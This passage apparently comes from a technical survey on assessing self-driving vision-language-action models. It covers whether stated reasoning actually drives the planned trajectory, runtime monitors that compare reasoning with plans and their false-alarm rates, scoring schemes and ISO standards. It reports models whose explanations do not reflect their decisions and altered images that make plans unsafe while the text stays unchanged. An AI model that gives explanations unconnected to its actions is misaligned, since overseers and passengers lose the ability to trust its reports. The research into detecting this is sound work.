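Deleting the reasoning text or replacing it with gibberish changed AutoVLA's and ORION's plans the most, while changing its meaning had much less effect. VLADriveBench found the same pattern for ORION with different images and edits. By contrast, deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning affected its plan no more than paraphrasing it did, but each change of meaning altered the plan. One plausible explanation is that Alpamayo 1.5 can usually make the same plan from its images and recent motion alone, so the text matters only when it contradicts them.

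No change to the meaning of the stated reasoning had more than about 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Manalu and colleagues treat this as weak coupling, but blanking the cameras is an odd baseline. This moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's plan by only 9.3 metres on average, probably because the model still had data on the car's past speed.

A more useful comparison is with how far the plan would have moved if it had followed the new text. A car that keeps driving at 15 m/s covers 96 metres in 6.4 seconds, the length of an Alpamayo plan. If it brakes at 3 m/s², it stops after 37.5 metres, so the two plans end 58.5 metres apart. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's plan by about 2.1 metres on average. Some edits only swapped left for right, which might require a metre or two, so the average doesn't show how often the model followed the new text. Comparing the movement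 after each edit with the movement that edit required would show this.

### Left, right and the bend in the road

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited reasoning describes the car's direction correctly. They took every scene where the text specified a move to the left or right, then looked at which side the trajectory ended on.

| Model | Scenes in which the sides matched | Median distance between "left" and "right" endpoints |
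|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (799-scene dataset) | 187 of 202 | 7.06 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 | 0.01 m |

Alpamayo 1.5 presents its text as the reason for its actions. Its score of 46% is no better than chance, but the measure has a serious flaw, so the result is less damning than it looks.

Whether a trajectory ends to the left or right depends on the road as well as the manoeuvre. A car that follows a bend of radius *R* for a distance *s* ends up about *s*²/(2*R*) to one side of its original heading. Over 96 metres, a bend with a radius of 500 metres moves the car 9.2 metres sideways. If the road bends right and the car moves 1 metre left within its lane to pass a parked truck, it still ends more than 8 metres to the right, and the measure counts a correct description as a contradiction. Even a bend with a radius of 4.6 kilometres, which a driver would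 hardly notice, would cancel a 1-metre move over the same distance.

The car may also pass the truck and return to the middle of its lane within 6.4 seconds, in which case the end of the trajectory shows no sign of the manoeuvre.

AutoVLA's better score may partly reflect different manoeuvres. The 7-metre gap between its endpoints suggests that many of its lefts and rights were turns at junctions, where the endpoint is a good indicator of direction. The published examples from Alpamayo 1.5 are small nudges, for which the endpoint is a poor indicator. Manalu and colleagues also gave AutoVLA driving instructions, which could have produced matching text and trajectories without one causing the other.

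So 71 out of 155 doesn't establish that Alpamayo 1.5 ignores its stated direction, although the trajectory that stayed the same when the truck vanished suggests that the model sometimes does. DriveAlignBench, another benchmark, measures relative to the lane, which removes the effect of the bend. A tester could also insert "nudge left" and "nudge right" in the same scene and compare the two plans, since the road would affect both equally.

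### Do the studies disagree about Alpamayo?

Nguyen and colleagues call Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning "strongly causal", and Manalu and colleagues describe the link between reasoning and action as weak, but their measurements differ less than their wording does.

VLADriveBench tested speed, and the direction result comes only from Manalu and colleagues. A model's text could easily affect whether it brakes but not where it steers. The two studies also used different images, and the unfamiliar simulator probably gave the text more influence than it has on real roads.

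The studies also measure effects at different times. In VLADriveBench, the stopped-car text reduced the distance travelled by 0.39 metres at two seconds. If the extra braking were constant, this reduction would grow with the square of time and reach about 4 metres at 6.4 seconds. Manalu and colleagues' largest effect at the end of the plan was 2.1 metres. The comparison is rough because the edits differed, but one might expect about a twofold difference from the change of images alone.

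Both studies found that the meaning of the reasoning text affects Alpamayo 1.5's plans more than Alpamayo-R1's. In VLADriveBench, the braking texts shortened R1's plans by only 0.04 to 0.07 metres. NVIDIA gave the newer model extra reinforcement learning, partly to make its reasoning and actions agree, and both studies link the improvement to that training. But Nguyen and colleagues report that the newer model also has a stronger language backbone and more training data, while Manalu and colleagues describe the two models as differing only in their final training. If Nguyen and colleagues are right, the comparison can't separate the effect of the reinforcement learning from the effects of the other changes.

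### Why consistency isn't enough

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) argues that a match between a model's text and its trajectory is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, so rewarding the model whenever the two match would not guarantee faithful reasoning.

The reasoning consists of a description of the scene, a justification and a named manoeuvre, followed by the trajectory. In a perfectly faithful model, each step would depend only on the one before it, so replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" would produce a right turn. A mismatch between steps is therefore evidence against faithfulness. But a model can also plan directly from the images and write text that happens to fit. Such a model would pass every consistency check even though its text had no influence on the car.

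The argument that consistency is necessary assumes that a model that acts on its text acts on the text's meaning. ORION's response to "depicts" shows that this assumption can fail, because the words affected the trajectory without any sensible relation between the two.

Foutter and colleagues trained a critic called Pinocchio to make five checks: whether the description fits the images, the justification fits the description, the manoeuvre fits the justification, and the trajectory fits both the manoeuvre and the justification. They trained it on judgments by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with a majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the check.

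They then trained a driving model with rewards for producing an accurate trajectory, passing Pinocchio's check and following the required format. The training data came from the United States, and the main test used about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

| Training | Average trajectory error | Consistent overall | Trajectory fits the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples only | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 43.2% |
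| Reward for accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Reward for matching an expert's reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Rewards including Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio made the model considerably more consistent than rewarding accuracy alone did, but the trajectory error rose by about 4%. It was less effective than the reward for expert reasoning at making descriptions match the images (69.2% versus 76.9%).

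The gain is hard to interpret for two reasons. Gemini supplied the labels for Pinocchio and also scored the final models, so some of the improvement may come from learning Gemini's preferences. A model can also become more consistent by changing its text to fit its plan, rather than the reverse. Consistency scores don't distinguish between these two changes, but replacing the text after training and checking whether the plan changes could.

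Foutter and colleagues also tested responses to 66 scenes edited with Gemini to include a hazard, such as a fire, an oncoming vehicle or a falling cyclist. They counted a success only if the model recognised the hazard and adjusted its trajectory for that reason. The model trained with Pinocchio succeeded in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is five scenes against three.

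The difference was larger in the trajectories alone. The Pinocchio model's plan responded properly in 31.8% of scenes and Alpamayo's in 15.4%. The painted images were unfamiliar to all the models, so the low scores don't measure how they would drive on a real road. Still, training for consistency didn't make the model good at handling these hazards.

### The same words for different actions

Even reasoning that reflects how the car decides may be too vague to predict what it will do. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAY THE SAME, ACT DIFFERENTLY*, gave a language model only Alpamayo's written reasoning and asked it to predict whether the planned trajectory would end with the car stopped. It was right in 84.3% of 1,181 clips. Always predicting that the car would still be moving would have been right in 75.5%.

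The text did carry information about the plan, which ended with the car stopped 63.6% of the time when the reader predicted a stop and 5.8% of the time when it predicted that the car would continue. But the clips had only 258 different texts, and 36.9% of the clips had exactly the same text as a clip with the opposite outcome. The most common text, about keeping distance from the vehicle ahead, appeared in 245 clips with planned distances from 10 to 208 metres.

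Giving the same reason for different plans isn't necessarily unfaithful, since keeping a distance can require stopping behind a queue or driving steadily behind a fast car. But a passenger or safety monitor who sees only the stated reason can't tell which the car has planned. Feng and colleagues also showed that deliberately altered images can make Alpamayo's plan unsafe without changing its text, so a monitor has to check the trajectory itself. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) proposes monitoring whether the reasoning matches the trajectory while the car drives.

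Rates of agreement between reasoning and action can vary widely for the same family of models, depending on whether the measure is a broad question about stopping or a detailed comparison of manoeuvres. *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026) examined 300 outputs from *Alpamayo-R1* and found an average consistency of only 48.3%.

A good score on questions about causes doesn't guarantee a good plan either, so a model's plans still need testing. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether driving models could identify which objects were affecting the car and what would happen if the scene changed. For example, a pedestrian beside a crosswalk has no effect on the car yet but would if they stepped out. The models' accuracy on these questions had no significant correlation with the accuracy of their trajectories. With only ten models, even a correlation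 of 0.6 would fall just short of significance, so the study can't rule out a moderate link.

### Binding the plan to the decision

Developers can also build the connection between stated reasoning and action into the model. In *Commit2Drive*, the model must choose to stop, slow down, keep its speed or accelerate, and give a target speed or stopping distance. A fixed rule derives the same kind of decision from any planned trajectory. For example, a plan counts as a stop if the car would be moving at less than 0.5 m/s after three seconds.

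A planner can't learn to follow such a decision from ordinary driving data. Each recorded scene contains one decision and one trajectory, so the planner can learn to reproduce the trajectory from the scene alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore added alternative trajectories along the same path, such as slowing down where the recorded driver kept going, and removed any that would cause a collision or break certain traffic rules. The same scene then had several correct trajectories, and the planner needed the stated decision to determine which one to produce.

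They compared the result with those of two earlier models, MindDrive and SimLingo. The table's two middle columns cover the same ten simulated routes. The last column comes from separate tests in which they forced the model to state a particular decision.

| Model | Plan contradicts stated decision | Car's later motion contradicts it | Plan follows a forced decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindDrive | 80.1% | 80.2% | 27% to 30% |
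| SimLingo | 59.6% | 19.4% | 32% on average |
| Commit2Drive | 1.8% | 52.4% | At least 99% |

The forced decisions are the strongest evidence that Commit2Drive's plan depends on its words. Much of this dependence came from the alternative trajectories. Without them, the plan followed every forced decision in only 32% of frames.

A model's text can predict an action without controlling it, as in SimLingo. Its commentary usually matched what the car went on to do, but forcing a different commentary rarely changed the plan to match. The planner could still follow language, since it carried out outside instructions to stop, slow down or speed up at least 94% of the time.

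In Commit2Drive, the car makes a new plan at every step, so it can state "slow down", plan to slow down, and replace that decision a moment later. Its plans can therefore match its stated decisions 98% of the time while its motion over the next 2.5 seconds contradicts those decisions in more than half of frames. An assessor should compare each stated decision with both the plan the car made at that moment and what the car does next.

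The method covers only speed, and it ties the plan to the model's decision but not to the reason for it. The planner receives the same "slow down" and target speed whether the model reacted to a cyclist or a shadow, so it would carry out a decision made for the wrong reason just as accurately.

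## Combining action and explanation in one assessment

A self-driving car may brake correctly but produce a false explanation, or it may hit a hazard that its explanation correctly describes. An assessor who has judged the action and the explanation separately still has to decide what the two results mean together. Atakishiyev and colleagues distinguish four cases, depending on whether the action and the explanation are each right or wrong.

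### Four cases and six video clips

They illustrated the cases with six clips of 4 to 12 seconds, three of real driving and three from a simulator. They asked Video-LLaVA, the video question-answering model discussed earlier, about each clip.

| Action | Explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Three clips of real driving, with ordinary questions that the model answered correctly |
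| Right | Wrong | The car turns right. Asked why it is turning left, the model answers that it is avoiding oncoming traffic |
| Wrong | Right | No clip, only an imagined one: the car runs a red light and the system answers that it should have stopped |
| Wrong | Wrong | The car runs a red light and the model answers that the light turned green |

The remaining clip had no traffic light in it, but the model described a red one after a leading question.

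A right action with a right explanation is the result developers want, though it doesn't prove that the explanation influenced the action.

When a car takes the right action but gives the wrong explanation, either the decision was based on a bad reason or the explanation misreports a good one. An assessor can often tell which by changing the scene. Suppose a car stops at a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting, but its explanation cites a red light when the light is green. The assessor can remove the pedestrian and run the scene again. If the car still stops, it was probably not responding to the pedestrian.

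When a model chooses the wrong action but gives the right explanation, the explanation helps engineers locate the fault. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) includes a real example of this, which the six clips lack. On a rainy street, the model correctly identified an obstacle on the left but still chose to turn left. The mistake therefore probably came after it identified the obstacle, when it chose the action.

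Atakishiyev and colleagues picked the six clips and their questions to probe the model, so three bad answers out of six is not an error rate, and the clips don't show how common any of these cases is. Two of the bad answers also followed questions with a false premise. Such questions test whether a model is easily led more than whether it can explain driving.

A bigger problem is that Video-LLaVA wasn't driving, so its answer about the green light doesn't show why the car ran the red one. In *Towards Trustworthy Automated Driving through Qualitative Scene Understanding and Explanations*, Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues (2024) built a different system that also explains driving it doesn't control, and they call its explanations "post-hoc rationalizations" for the same reason.

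A later test in *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) used four clips and another video model, and added follow-up questions about what would have happened if the scene had been different. It counted an explanation as faithful if the model also answered these questions correctly. But a knowledgeable bystander could answer all of them without knowing anything about the car's software.

### Is being wrong twice the worst case?

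Atakishiyev and colleagues call a wrong action with a wrong explanation the most undesirable case, because the explanation can't help anyone correct the action. This is true if the explanation is unfaithful as well as false. But a false explanation can still be faithful, like the 85 mph message from the car that misread a speed limit sign. If a car runs a red light because its software classified the light as green, the explanation "the light is green" shows an engineer what went wrong. It also gives a passenger who can see the red light a reason to press the stop button.

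Suppose the car instead announces "the light is red, stopping" but drives on. The explanation describes the scene correctly and names the right manoeuvre, so many assessors would count it as right. But it could do more harm than the false one, because a passenger who hears it may wait for the car to brake. At 15 m/s, the car travels another 30 metres if the passenger waits two seconds.

The amount of harm matters more than the explanation in any case. Hitting a pedestrian is more serious than running a red light at an empty junction, even if the car's explanation is perfect in the first case and false in the second.

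During testing, the most dangerous case may be a right action with a wrong explanation. A test that checks only the action will catch wrong actions, whatever their explanation, but it will pass a car that took the right action for a bad reason. The developer may then release that car onto roads where the same bad reason leads to a wrong action.

### DriveAlignBench

A more informative test would take the explanation from the same model that drives. Yu, Feng and Elbaum did this in *Drive the Thoughts* with DriveAlignBench, a set of 150 pairs, each containing Alpamayo 1.5's stated reasoning and its trajectory. The model drove in simulated scenes that NVIDIA reconstructed from real drives.

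They first judged the reasoning without looking at the trajectory. To count as reliable, the reasoning had to cite only facts that were true and visible, propose a safe manoeuvre, and give facts that plausibly justified it.

| Condition | Example of a failure | Pairs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Keeping distance from a vehicle ahead that is actually in the next lane | 43 |
| Safe manoeuvre | Moving left to overtake while a car approaches in the opposite lane | 7 |
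| Coherence | Changing into a merging vehicle's lane in order to yield to it | 6 |

Six pairs failed two conditions, so 50 failed overall and 100 passed. The reasoning was reliable in 61 of 75 cases of lane keeping and 40 of 52 cases of following another vehicle. It was reliable less often for manoeuvres in which a mistake could put the car in somebody else's path: 16 of 42 lane changes and 3 of 8 cases of yielding.

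For the 100 reliable pairs, they then checked whether the trajectory carried out the stated manoeuvre. They labelled a pair inconsistent if the trajectory contradicted, omitted or clearly departed from the manoeuvre, for example by only slowing down when the stated manoeuvre was a stop. They also recorded whether the trajectory would create a hazard.

| Trajectory | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
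| Inconsistent with the reasoning | 7 | 19 | 26 |
| Consistent with the reasoning | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 9 | 91 | 100 |

Inconsistent plans were unsafe 27% of the time, compared with 3% for consistent plans. A difference this large would arise by chance about once in 1,000 times.

The labels are less reliable than the statistics. One author labelled most of the pairs, and a second independently checked only ten. The annotators could also see the text when they judged the trajectory, so a mismatch between the two may have made them more likely to see a hazard.

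The 50 pairs with unreliable reasoning included another eight unsafe trajectories, bringing the total to 17. A check that applies only to pairs with reliable reasoning therefore excludes nearly half of the unsafe trajectories, and it would catch only 7 of the 17 even if it detected every inconsistency.

A car on the road would also need software to decide which reasoning is reliable, a step that people did by hand for DriveAlignBench. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) presents TRUST, which screens Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning automatically. TRUST caught 86.4% of the reasoning that another AI model had judged incorrect and wrongly flagged 10.3% of the rest. Because only 24.1% of the reasoning had been judged incorrect, about 27% of what TRUST flagged was flagged wrongly. When a different model judged 100 of the scenes, TRUST caught only 71.2% of the incorrect reasoning.

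TRUST can also steer the model towards better text. This raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0%, but it made 5.6% of the previously correct texts incorrect.

### Checking the plan against the lane

Yu and colleagues automated the comparison of text and trajectory by having AI judges score how well the two matched, from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raised an alarm. At first the judges received only the car's planned positions and speeds, and they often mistook a bend in the road for a manoeuvre.

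The lane-relative check also gives the judge the car's distance from the centre of its lane. For each route the car could follow on a detailed map, software calculates the distance from every planned position to the route's centre line. It keeps the route with the smallest sum of squared distances.

In one scene, the text called for the car to nudge left around a trash bin, but the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading because the lane curved right. Relative to the lane, the car did move left, as the text described, from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of it.

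Choosing the route that fits best may miss a wrong turn. If the car takes the wrong branch at a fork, the software will measure the car's position against that branch and record it as well centred. The judge also receives the change in heading, which may reveal the mistake.

| Check | Inconsistent plans found (of 26) | Consistent plans flagged (of 74) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules for matching phrases to movements | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
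| Positions only, Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | Not measured |
| Lane-relative, Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | Not measured |
| Lane-relative, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Lane-relative, Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Lane-relative, Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

With Opus 5.5 as the judge, the lane-relative check found 81% of the inconsistent plans (recall), and 84% of the plans it flagged were inconsistent (precision). Researchers often combine these into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which was 0.82 here and 0.61 when the same judge had only positions.

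Speed is a problem for the more accurate judges. Alpamayo makes a new plan every tenth of a second, but a car at 15 m/s travels 56 metres in the time DeepSeek takes to judge one. Jev, which returns probabilities for each score instead of writing text, can almost keep up with Alpamayo, but it wrongly flagged 30% of the consistent plans.

Yu and colleagues also tried requiring two alarms in a row, using the Qwen judge. On the 92 pairs with enough history, this raised precision from 58% to 88% but cut recall from 88% to 60%.

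### When one plan in 10,000 is unsafe

An inconsistent plan isn't necessarily dangerous, so the check is worse at finding unsafe plans than inconsistent ones. With Opus 5.5, it flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe plans and 18 of the 91 safe ones, so 28% of its 25 alarms were for unsafe plans.

But 9% of the plans in this test were unsafe, and the share should be far smaller in ordinary driving. Suppose it is one in 10,000 and the check performs as it did in the test. Out of a million plans, it would give these results:

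| | Unsafe plans | Safe plans |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 78 | 197,782 |

A plan that triggers the alarm is about four times as likely to be unsafe as the average plan, but unsafe plans are so rare that only about one alarm in 2,500 would be correct. At ten plans a second, the car would raise an average of two false alarms every second.

Ordinary driving might cause fewer false alarms than scenes the researchers chose for variety. But for half of the alarms to be correct, the check could flag only about one safe plan in 13,000, and in the test it flagged one in five. To show that the rate was that low, testers would also need a much bigger test, with about 39,000 safe plans and no false alarms by the 3/*n* rule.

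The detection rate is uncertain too. With only nine unsafe plans, the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 97%. In a second set of 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, the same check flagged seven.

Whether an alarm is useful depends on how it is used. A car that braked hard at every alarm would be undrivable and would probably cause rear-end crashes. An engineer looking for mistakes in recorded drives could still save a lot of work by checking only the flagged plans, because one in 2,500 of those would be unsafe, compared with one in 10,000 of all plans. But they would miss about a fifth of the unsafe plans.

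The check did better in the test than two simple monitors that did not use the text. One raised an alarm whenever another road user was within the area the car could reach in two seconds. It caught four of the nine unsafe plans but also flagged 33 safe ones. Yu and colleagues warn that more advanced monitors of this kind might do better.

### Averages, products and gates

Many assessors will want a single score for the action and the explanation. Suppose they score the safety of the action as *A* and the explanation as *E*, each from 0 to 1. They could average the two scores, multiply them, or use a gate, which counts *E* only if *A* reaches some minimum.

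The following table applies each method to a car approaching a pedestrian in its lane. The scores are invented, and the gate requires *A* to be at least 0.8.

| What the car does | *A* | *E* | Average | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the pedestrian perfectly and hits them | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | Fail |
| Stops in good time and explains nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | Pass, explanation 0 |
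| Describes the pedestrian perfectly, brakes late and just misses them | 0.4 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | Fail |
| Stops in good time, slightly abruptly, with a vague explanation | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.36 | Pass, explanation 0.4 |

Averaging gives the car that hits the pedestrian the same score as the car that stops silently, and it ranks the near miss above both safe stops. Multiplying correctly gives the collision a zero, but it also gives the silent stop a zero and still ranks the near miss first. Only the gate separates the safe responses from the dangerous ones.

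Giving the action more weight in the average reduces the problem without removing it. Suppose the action counts for 90% of the score and the explanation for 10%. A car that crashes in one scene out of 100 and has explanations rated 0.95 scores 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.986, which is higher than the 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 scored by a car that never crashes but has explanations rated 0.8.

Real results can be misleading in the same way. NVIDIA trained a small version of *Alpamayo-R1* with rewards for good reasoning, for consistency between reasoning and action, and for safety. It wisely reported the results separately. The last two columns of the table show what an assessor would get by combining them, with the reasoning grade divided by 5 and the share of scenes without a close encounter as the safety score.

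| Rewards in training | Reasoning grade (0 to 5) | Consistency | Close encounters | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% | 0.724 | 0.358 |
| Reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% | 0.791 | 0.449 |
| Reasoning and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% | 0.896 | 0.718 |
| Reasoning, consistency and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% | 0.891 | 0.703 |

The safety reward cut close encounters by 40%, from 6.2% to 3.7% of scenes, but both combined scores fell. Small losses in reasoning and consistency outweighed the gain in safety, which was only 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the assessment had required close encounters in at most 4% of scenes, only the last version would have passed.

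The table also shows that reasoning can sound better while matching the driving less closely. When NVIDIA rewarded only the reasoning, the reasoning grade rose by nearly half, but consistency between the reasoning and the driving fell from 0.62 to 0.53.

*PlanWAM* (2026) describes how NAVSIM, the driving benchmark discussed earlier, scores each scene and then takes the mean. High scores in other scenes can offset a failure at the gate, so an assessor should report separately how many scenes failed the gate.

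Exceptions can weaken a gate too. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), the newer version of NAVSIM's score doesn't penalise a plan for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke in the recording. This sensibly excuses swerving across a solid line to avoid a fallen cyclist, but it could also excuse running a red light if the recorded driver ran it.

### Published scores

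Few published scores rate a driving action and its explanation together. Many more combine several marks for a model's written answers about driving, and in these scores good writing can often offset dangerous advice.

*Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025) scores a recommended action on safety (weight 2), efficiency (weight 1), and whether the system could carry it out (weight 2). An action with no marks for safety and full marks for the other two gets 3/5, or 60%.

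In the *WaymoQA* (2025) benchmark, an AI judge gives each answer up to 50 points for correctness, 30 for completeness and 20 for clarity. A thorough and clear answer that recommends the wrong manoeuvre could therefore get 50 out of 100. The judge's instructions reduce this risk by requiring it to treat the final manoeuvre as the most important factor in correctness and not to reward wordy answers that get the main fact wrong.

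DriveLM, a widely used set of driving questions, combines four measures into a final score. *Prune2Drive* (2025) lists the weights as 0.4 for a grade from ChatGPT and 0.2 each for accuracy, language and matching objects. According to *LMAD* (2025), the ChatGPT grade mainly covers questions about planning, so a model that got every planning question wrong and everything else right could still score about 0.6.

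*Driving with InternVL* (2024) compares two versions of a model that competed on DriveLM, and this trade-off affected their ranking. The second version had lower accuracy than the first (0.734 versus 0.772), but a higher ChatGPT grade (65.3 versus 60.0 out of 100) and a higher final score (0.600 versus 0.586).

Scores for the explanation alone can also hide serious errors. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) adds up four ratings from 0 to 2, for grounding, absence of invented details, specificity and coherence. An explanation that invents an important object gets zero for absence of invented details but could still get 6 out of 8 overall, though the paper reports the rate of severe inventions separately. DriveAlignBench, which requires all of its conditions to hold, would reject such an explanation.

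Hosseini Azad and colleagues propose a score that combines action and explanation. Their model takes a dashboard camera image and chooses among four actions and 21 reasons. They compared its choices with human labels and calculated a joint F1 score, which counts only valid pairs of action and reason, such as stopping for a pedestrian. The model's F1 score was 0.710 for actions, 0.551 for reasons and 0.487 for pairs. A simple average of the first two is 0.63, so the joint score prevents good actions from making up for bad reasons.

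The paper interprets an F1 score of 0.487 as the right decision for the right reason in 48.73% of cases, but an F1 score isn't a share of cases. If an image has two correct pairs of action and explanation and the model finds only one, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, so the incomplete answer still gets an F1 score of 0.67.

The joint score also gives a failure to stop for a pedestrian the same weight as an unnecessary stop on a clear road. It averages over images, so rare hazards have little effect on it. The model's F1 score for identifying a traffic light as the reason was 0.795, but only 0.114 for riders, such as cyclists. Traffic lights were a labelled reason in 5,255 images and riders in 233.

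The model scores the possible actions first and then uses those scores to select its reasons. Even a perfect joint score therefore wouldn't show that the stated reasons led to the action.

Some benchmarks avoid these problems by reporting action and explanation separately. Chembu and colleagues average four ratings of a model's reasoning but keep its trajectory error out of the average. *nuReasoning* (2026) also scores answers and plans separately, and its planning score is

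score = *NC* × *DA* × (0.3 × *EP* + 0.2 × *C* + 0.5 × *HL*)

As in NAVSIM's formula, the first two terms are gates for collisions (*NC*) and for staying on the drivable area (*DA*). The bracketed terms are progress (*EP*), comfort (*C*) and similarity to the recorded human driver (*HL*). The large weight on similarity penalises safe plans that differ from the human's driving.

### Whether a safe car needs to explain itself

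The case for ignoring explanations is fairly strong. Waymo's lower injury rate can be calculated by counting crashes, without reading the software's reasons. The safe-distance rules described earlier also require only the positions and speeds of road users and some assumptions about braking. If a car keeps avoiding crashes in a wide range of tests and on real roads, failing it for poor explanations could keep a safer driver off the road.

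A car may even drive better because of reasoning that it never writes down. *nuReasoning* describes a driving model that was trained on written reasoning but produced none when it drove. It scored 73.1 out of 100 for planning, compared with 65.0 for the same model trained only on trajectories, and its average distance from the human driver's path was 1.56 metres instead of 1.94. An assessor who required stated reasoning would have no reasoning to assess in that model.

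*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* argues that strong reasoning doesn't automatically produce safe control, and recommends judging a model's language by whether it leads to safer plans.

The usual argument for assessing explanations alongside actions is that explanations can reveal right actions taken for wrong reasons. Suppose a car stops at a crossing only because the car ahead has stopped, and every test includes a car ahead. It will pass every test but fail to stop for a pedestrian when there is no car ahead. If its explanation mentions only the car ahead, an assessor has a good reason to repeat the test without that car.

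*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) tested six open-source vision-language models on driving decisions. Their accuracy was competitive, but they relied heavily on patterns in language, responded little when the scene changed, and made confident decisions even without an image. Their explanations were still plausible, so reading them would not have exposed the problem. The study found it by changing and removing the images.

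Explanations are therefore more useful for choosing tests than for replacing them. In a scene with ten road users, removing each one in turn takes ten runs, and removing every possible pair takes another 45. The tester can start with the road users mentioned in the car's explanation, but should also remove a few that aren't mentioned, because the explanation may not reflect how the car made its decision.

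Assessing explanations alongside actions helps most where there is little driving evidence. Explanations matter less on the streets where Waymo's cars already drive, because the cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles. But those miles are weaker evidence about a new software release or a snowy city, where the assessor needs to know whether the reasons for past good decisions will still apply.

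An assessor can use the gate in the same way. A car that acts safely passes the first stage even if it explains itself poorly, but the assessor then runs extra tests of the same scene. If the car at the crossing drives on once the car ahead is gone, the assessor records an unsafe action and fails the car for it.

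## Engineering standards for evaluating driving decisions

Engineering standards give developers and assessors a common procedure for deciding which hazards to look for, how much testing is enough and what to record. Most of the standards for self-driving cars come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

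ISO is revising most of these documents. It lists every part of ISO 26262 as due for revision, and the British standards body, BSI, tracks the drafts on its page *Safety and security of electrical and electronic components in road vehicles*. ISO dates a working draft of the next ISO 21448 to July 2026. In the table, PAS means publicly available specification and TS means technical specification. Both are published with less formal agreement than a full ISO standard.

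| Document | Subject | Current edition | Next edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards caused by faults | Second, 2018 | Drafts open for comment since October 14, 2026 |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise without a fault | First, 2022 | Working draft |
| ISO 34502 | Scenario-based evaluation | First, 2022 | None listed |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | First, 2024 | Two-part standard proposed |
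| ISO/TS 5083 | A whole ADS at Level 3 or 4 | First, 2025 | Drafting due to begin in February 2027 |

*What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), by the safety company UL, predicted that the standard's third edition would not appear before 2027. That looks right, because the 12-week ballot on one of the drafts runs into January.

### ISO 26262: rating a fault

Under ISO 26262, an evaluator lists the ways a system could malfunction and pairs each with a driving situation in which it could hurt someone. The evaluator then rates each pair on three scales.

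| Scale | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S0, no injuries | S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries |
| Exposure | E0, the situation almost never arises | E4, the situation arises very often |
| Controllability | C0, generally controllable | C3, difficult or impossible to control |

Exposure measures how often the car is in the situation, not how often the part fails.

Together, the ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which determines how rigorously engineers must guard against the malfunction. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the shortcut of adding the three numbers. A total of 10 means ASIL D (the strictest level), 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. If the total is 6 or less, or any rating is zero, ordinary quality management is enough.

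Suppose a computer fault freezes the car's speed command on a city street, so the car keeps going when it should brake for a pedestrian. The pedestrian could die, so severity is S3. The car drives on city streets every day, so exposure is E4. In a Level 2 car, the supervising driver can usually brake in time, so an evaluator might rate controllability C2. The three ratings add up to 9, which gives ASIL C. A more optimistic evaluator who chose C1 would get ASIL B for the same fault, so the result depends partly on judgment.

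Engineers also set a safety goal for every hazard with an ASIL and derive all later safety requirements from these goals, as *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) explains. Here the goal might be that no single computer fault can stop the car from braking. Engineers could meet it with a second computer that monitors the first and can apply the brakes itself. ISO 26262 lets them build two redundant parts to lower ASILs, but only if the parts are sufficiently independent.

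### Controllability with no driver

Nobody in a robotaxi is in a position to brake. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* concludes that the controllability rating will generally rise to C3 from Level 3 upwards, because the person in the car may be blind or may never have learned to drive. With a C3 rating, the frozen speed command scores 10, which makes it ASIL D.

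Fixing controllability at C3 is cautious, but it makes the ratings less informative. Any potentially fatal hazard in everyday traffic is rated ASIL D, whether other road users could avoid the car easily or not at all.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes two replacements for controllability. "Transferability" is the system's ability to switch to a safe fallback when a part fails, and "predictability" is how well people outside the car can anticipate what it will do.

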